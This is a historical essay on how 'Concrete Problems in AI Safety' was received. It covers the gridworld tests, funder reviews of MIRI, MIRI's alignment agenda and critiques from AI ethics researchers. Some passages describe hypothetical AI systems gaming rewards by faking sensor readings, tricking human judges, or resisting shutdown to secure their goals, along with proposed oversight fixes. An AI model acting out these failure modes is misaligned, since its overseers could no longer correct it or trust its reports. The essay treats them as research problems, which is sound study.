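Leike and colleagues tested two well-known learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily. In worlds where the reward and the hidden score differed, the agents tended to get a good reward but a poor score. This was almost inevitable, because their training included no information about the hidden score. The failures in worlds where the reward was right were more informative. In one, the agents learned to walk round a pool of lava but did not reliably avoid it when it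 was moved for the test.

The test worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike and colleagues, cover four of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*: negative side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. Another, in which the supervisor is sometimes absent, is close to the fifth, scalable oversight. Other worlds test problems outside the five, such as whether an agent lets people interrupt it. Leike and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* as one of several recent attempts to turn worries about AI into technical problems.

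None of the gridworlds researchers had written *Concrete Problems*, so the gridworlds are better evidence of its spread than either OpenAI project. But the agenda had reached this second laboratory through people who already cared about safety. Leike had just worked with Christiano and Amodei on the human-judgement experiment. His co-author Shane Legg appears in the acknowledgements of *Concrete Problems*, and Victoria Krakovna had announced that paper for the Future of Life Institute. Laurent Orseau had co-written the "kill switch" paper.

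### Citations and salaries

Citation counts are of limited use for looking beyond this circle. Today's total includes citations made after 2017, and even a count for the first eighteen months would need careful reading. In October 2016 a White House report on AI discussed the paper's open problems, as MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) noted. This recognition came quickly, but it came from a government and involved no research on any of the five problems. Christiano and colleagues cited the paper to explain why their subject mattered and took their method from elsewhere. A count can also miss relevant work, such as Littman's research on how to specify goals, which he did not think of as a contribution to long-term safety.

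Staffing is a stricter test, because a laboratory has to pay for it. In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's safety team was himself and Christiano, with a third person due to join within weeks. Both had co-written *Concrete Problems*. Later in the interview he said that three or four people did technical safety work, out of about 55 staff. Even the higher figure is only about 7 per cent of the staff at a laboratory that had made safe AI one of its founding aims. Amodei said that plenty of people in the AI community cared about safety, but too few applicants were also good enough at machine learning, and OpenAI would not lower its standards for people who wanted to work on safety.

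## How did MIRI, effective altruists and AI ethics researchers respond?

Open Philanthropy endorsed *Concrete Problems* on 22 June 2016, in the week of its release. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, wrote that the funder was "very excited" about the paper and recommended it to anyone who wanted a sense of the "tractability" of reducing risks from advanced AI. Effective altruists use that word to mean how much progress extra money or work would bring on a problem. Tractability was the weak point in the case for funding AI safety, because critics such as Andrew Ng held that nobody could do anything useful yet. Karnofsky also offered the paper as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund.

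Karnofsky disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and advisers of Open Philanthropy, so its praise was not independent. The four were almost certainly Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, whom Open Philanthropy lists as technical advisers on its page about a 2016 grant to MIRI. Karnofsky and two colleagues, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey, had also discussed the paper with its authors before the release. The paper's authors had therefore probably helped Open Philanthropy form its view of which research was promising. This makes the endorsement weak evidence of the paper's merit, though it is still good evidence of where Open Philanthropy was likely to direct its money.

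MIRI's newsletter called the paper "a very promising new AI safety research agenda". According to Conn's transcript, Amodei told Seth Baum in August that the reaction among people worried about long-term risks had been "pretty positive". But some of those people thought the paper's approach would not be enough.

### MIRI's machine learning agenda

In May 2016, before *Concrete Problems* appeared, MIRI announced that it would study machine learning alongside agent foundations, its mathematical programme on the design of an ideal reasoning agent. The new programme was therefore not a reply to the paper. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), the written agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, does discuss *Concrete Problems* and acknowledges "a fair amount of overlap". It credits Christiano with many of its initial ideas, and Amodei and Olah with some. All three co-wrote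 *Concrete Problems*. Much of the overlap probably comes from conversations with them, so it does not show that the paper influenced MIRI or that the two groups reached the same list independently.

| Topic in MIRI's agenda | What researchers would have to achieve | Closest problem in *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Make a system notice when its training data leave the answer open | Distributional shift |
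| Informed oversight | Make a system's actions easy for a supervisor to judge | Scalable oversight |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Make a system pursue a state of the world instead of a sensor reading | Reward hacking |
| Impact measures | Penalise unwanted side effects and allow wanted ones | Negative side effects |
| Robust human imitation | Make a system do what a trusted person would do | None |
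| Conservative concepts | Keep a system to ordinary examples of a thing, such as screwdrivers of normal size | None |
| Mild optimization | Make a system stop once it has done a task well enough | None |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Remove a system's reasons to deceive people, gather resources or resist shutdown | None, though the paper mentions shutdown |

Safe exploration has no counterpart in MIRI's list. Where the two agendas match, MIRI usually set a stricter goal. Taylor and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with a parable about a neural network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In its training photographs, all the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Amodei and colleagues would have been pleased with a system that accurately estimated its own uncertainty on unfamiliar data,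 but Taylor and colleagues wanted a guarantee that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning can give such a guarantee in simple cases. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far, answers when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. If it were shown an American tank in sunshine, its "tank type" and "brightness" hypotheses would disagree, so it would ask. But efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee fails if the true hypothesis is not in the set.

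Scalable oversight deals with cases in which people can't check a system's work often enough, whereas informed oversight deals with cases in which they check the work and still can't judge it accurately. For example, a system that writes novels might plagiarise one, because copying is easier than detecting a copy. More frequent checks would not help much. Christiano had suggested training the system to submit a report with each novel, listing the works it borrowed from, even when the report lowers the novel's score. Taylor and colleagues conceded that nobody knew what kind of report would expose forms of cheating that the designers had not thought of.

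Their treatment of reward hacking is the most mathematical part of the agenda. Suppose a system should put a sandwich in a room. It could instead hold a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera, put a rock on the scale and trick the human judge. Taylor and colleagues suggest scoring each state of the world *S* by

*U*(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖².

Here *G* is a state that certainly contains a sandwich, and φ reduces a state to a short list of numbers that predict what the system would observe next. The closer a state's numbers are to those of *G*, the higher its score. The photograph scores badly because moving the camera would reveal the paper. The system could still cheat by feeding itself a complete simulation, in which every later observation shows a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues proposed blocking this by allowing φ to change only slowly, but had not tested the idea. Just before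 entering the simulation, the system could still look and find no sandwich, so the state's numbers would be far from those of *G* and could not quickly move close to them.

Taylor and colleagues added a problem about side effects to those that Amodei and colleagues had found. A system told to build a house with as little impact as possible might build it and then keep the owner out, because the owner's new life there would count as impact. They suggested treating the effects of the finished house as wanted.

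Mild optimization has no real equivalent in *Concrete Problems*. A system that must make only 1,000 paper clips might still use every resource it can find to check its count. A designer could tell it to accept any plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but the first such plan it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible. Jessica Taylor's alternative, quantilization, picks at random from the best 1 per cent of possible actions. Suppose, using figures that are not from the agenda, that one of 10,000 plans is disastrous and also scores highest. A system that maximises its score picks that plan every time, while a quantilizer picks it once in 100 times. The difficulty is finding a set of plans in which a random choice is safe but the top 1 per cent still completes the task.

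### What can weak systems teach?

Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's machine learning team, explained the need for this work in a conference talk that MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. In her example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for making a sandwich. A weak robot can earn the reward only by making the sandwich, but a robot capable of taking the button away would do better to press it itself. A robot designed to value the sandwich instead of the button might still have reason to stop people from switching it off, since that could raise its chance of making the sandwich from 99.9 to 99.9999 per cent. Tests on the weak robot would reveal neither problem. Taylor and colleagues therefore rejected solutions that work on present systems but would predictably fail on highly capable ones.

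MIRI went further in a fundraising post that autumn. It argued that people could make only a small fraction of possible smarter-than-human systems pursue the intended goals, and that researchers would probably fail to build one of these unless they understood in principle how their systems reason. MIRI wanted to develop that theory early, so that the builders of the first general systems would have more understandable techniques to choose from. It also avoided problems that universities and companies were well placed to solve. This explains how MIRI could praise *Concrete Problems* and still work mainly on something else. But MIRI acknowledged that the post gave no argument for one of its main choices, to study how systems reason and plan more than what goals they have.

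Amodei thought general problems should show up in current systems. He told Wiblin in July 2017 that the same kind of thing could go wrong with an AGI as with a simple agent playing a video game. A year earlier he had told Baum that his difference with the long-term safety community was "tactical". He valued the "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher predicts a failure, tests for it, finds that the system has only part of the problem, and tries again.

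By 2017 the difference with MIRI seemed to be less about tactics. Amodei told Wiblin that he disagreed with "folks at places like MIRI" who thought that catastrophe was the default outcome or that avoiding it required solving "some incredibly hard math problem". He thought there might be a better than even chance that people would see how to make AGI safe as it got closer. He still accepted that a powerful enough AGI could destroy humanity if its makers handled safety badly enough, and he wanted people to take this "tail risk" seriously. He compared safety research to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke usually comes from a barbecue.

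OpenAI's boat race supports Amodei on reward hacking, because a weak agent showed a failure that theorists had described. It does little to address the sandwich example, since an agent in a racing game cannot reach its off switch. Neither side had experimental evidence about failures of that kind. Amodei relied on the record of experiment in other sciences, while MIRI relied on reasoning about machines that nobody had built.

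### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy had to take a position on this dispute in 2016, when it decided how much to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for five recent results, all of which came from agent foundations. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the first four results, and eight outside academics wrote further reviews. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

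The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. It did not thoroughly review MIRI's machine learning agenda, because MIRI had done very little work on it yet.

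All four technical advisers had co-written *Concrete Problems*, so people with one research agenda were helping to judge another. The outside academics offered some protection against bias, because they too were mostly unimpressed. But Open Philanthropy had asked them only about MIRI's progress. Its own staff and advisers judged whether the research was relevant to reducing risk, the point on which Amodei and MIRI disagreed. Bias is not the only explanation, however. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, and Open Philanthropy called its verdict on relevance "particularly tentative".

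MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions. Because it expected this whether or not it had made real progress, the poor reviews are weaker evidence against MIRI than they seem, and the correct prediction is not evidence in its favour.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding MIRI anyway. MIRI had described the problem of giving machines the right values when few others were working on it, and its unusual pessimism might help it find flaws in standard approaches. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had made some mainstream researchers dismiss the problem or fear being associated with MIRI. Kaufman heard similar hostility from researchers in 2017.

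Not all effective altruists accepted MIRI's defence. One commenter on the fundraising post doubted that experts would need such long discussions to see the value of good research. The commenter bet Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable, and later reported losing the bet.

### Fairness and the Google Photos case

Amodei and colleagues listed six related topics they did not try to cover: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They gave each topic one question and a few citations. On fairness, for example, they asked how to make sure machine learning systems don't discriminate. They wrote that research on these topics was urgent and that a "fruitful intersection" with their own problems was likely, but did not say where the two might overlap.

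The paper's section on distributional shift warns of offensive errors but does not mention an obvious example, the "gorillas" error in Google Photos, although three of the authors worked at Google. Amodei did blame distributional shift for the error when he spoke to Baum, and said that the software should have been very careful about labelling a picture unlike those it had seen before.

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, used the same case in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, an opinion article in the New York Times on 26 June 2016. She also cited Nikon cameras that misread Asian people as blinking and Hewlett-Packard webcams that had difficulty recognising people with dark skin. She wrote that a system trained on photographs of mostly white people will be worse at recognising everyone else.

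Amodei and Crawford therefore gave nearly the same technical explanation, but it leads to different remedies. Software that could detect its own uncertainty might have left the photographs unlabeled. That would have spared black users the insult but still given them a worse product. Crawford's examples suggest that the people missing from the training data tend to belong to the same groups each time, and better uncertainty estimates would not correct that.

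Crawford also objected to where attention and money were going. In the New York Times, she wrote that warnings from Elon Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, and called the "hand-wringing" a distraction from discrimination that was already happening. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that for people already facing bias "the threats are here". Olah had complained that same week about speculative discussion of AI. Both wanted researchers to look at existing systems, but Olah was trying to improve research on accidents, while Crawford wanted to know who was being harmed.

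In October 2016, Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo set out an alternative in *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*, a comment in *Nature*. They neither discuss nor cite *Concrete Problems*, but the comment has only three pages and ten references, so the omission is not a rejection. They knew of technical safety research, since they cite Orseau and Armstrong's "big red button" paper as an example of "deploy and comply", their name for companies taking basic steps to avoid outside scrutiny. They put Google's correction of its photo software in the same category. *Concrete Problems* had cited an article by Calo under policy.

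Crawford and Calo wanted "social-systems analysis", which considers how a system affects everyone involved and whether anyone should build it. They cite a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of patients who needed further care.

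This is an accident as *Concrete Problems* defines the term, since nobody intended the advice and it could have killed people. But a test on more records from the same hospital could easily have missed the fault, because those records would contain the same gap. Finding it required somebody who knew how the hospital treated asthma. The example supports Crawford and Calo's case for studying institutions, and suggests that the two fields had more to offer each other than their few citations indicate.

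Bird, Barocas, Crawford and colleagues again came close to the subject of "Concrete Problems" in a paper for a fairness workshop in November 2016. *Exploring or Exploiting?* discussed autonomous systems that experiment on people, including in transport and health care. Amodei and colleagues had asked how an agent can learn without trying anything disastrous, whereas Bird and colleagues raised the ethical questions of experimenting on the public.

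### A later critique

The most direct criticism from AI ethics came after 2017. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a short workshop paper whose references end in 2020, compares three of the five problems with failures of real systems. In one of these failures, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Raji and Dobbe treat this as a safe exploration problem because Uber was driving an unfinished system on public roads to gather data for its software.

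The software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator who should have taken over was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

The Uber case fits safe exploration only loosely, since the car was not trying a new action to see what would happen. Distributional shift may describe the missed pedestrian better. But changing the label does not answer Raji and Dobbe's objection, because Uber already had a form of human oversight and people neglected it. *Concrete Problems* looks for the causes of accidents in objectives, data and learning methods, and none of its five categories covers managers who don't use the safeguards they have.

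Raji and Dobbe also questioned the definition of an accident in "Concrete Problems", which depends on what the designer intended. A company may know that its system harms people and build it anyway. They cite Netflix, which was sued after a contest to improve its recommendations exposed customers' private viewing records. Amodei and colleagues had recognised that side effects matter because they harm other people's interests, but they wrote for designers who want to avoid that harm. Other harm occurs before a system does anything, as when companies pay workers badly to label disturbing images for its training data, and changing the system's later behaviour would not help those workers.
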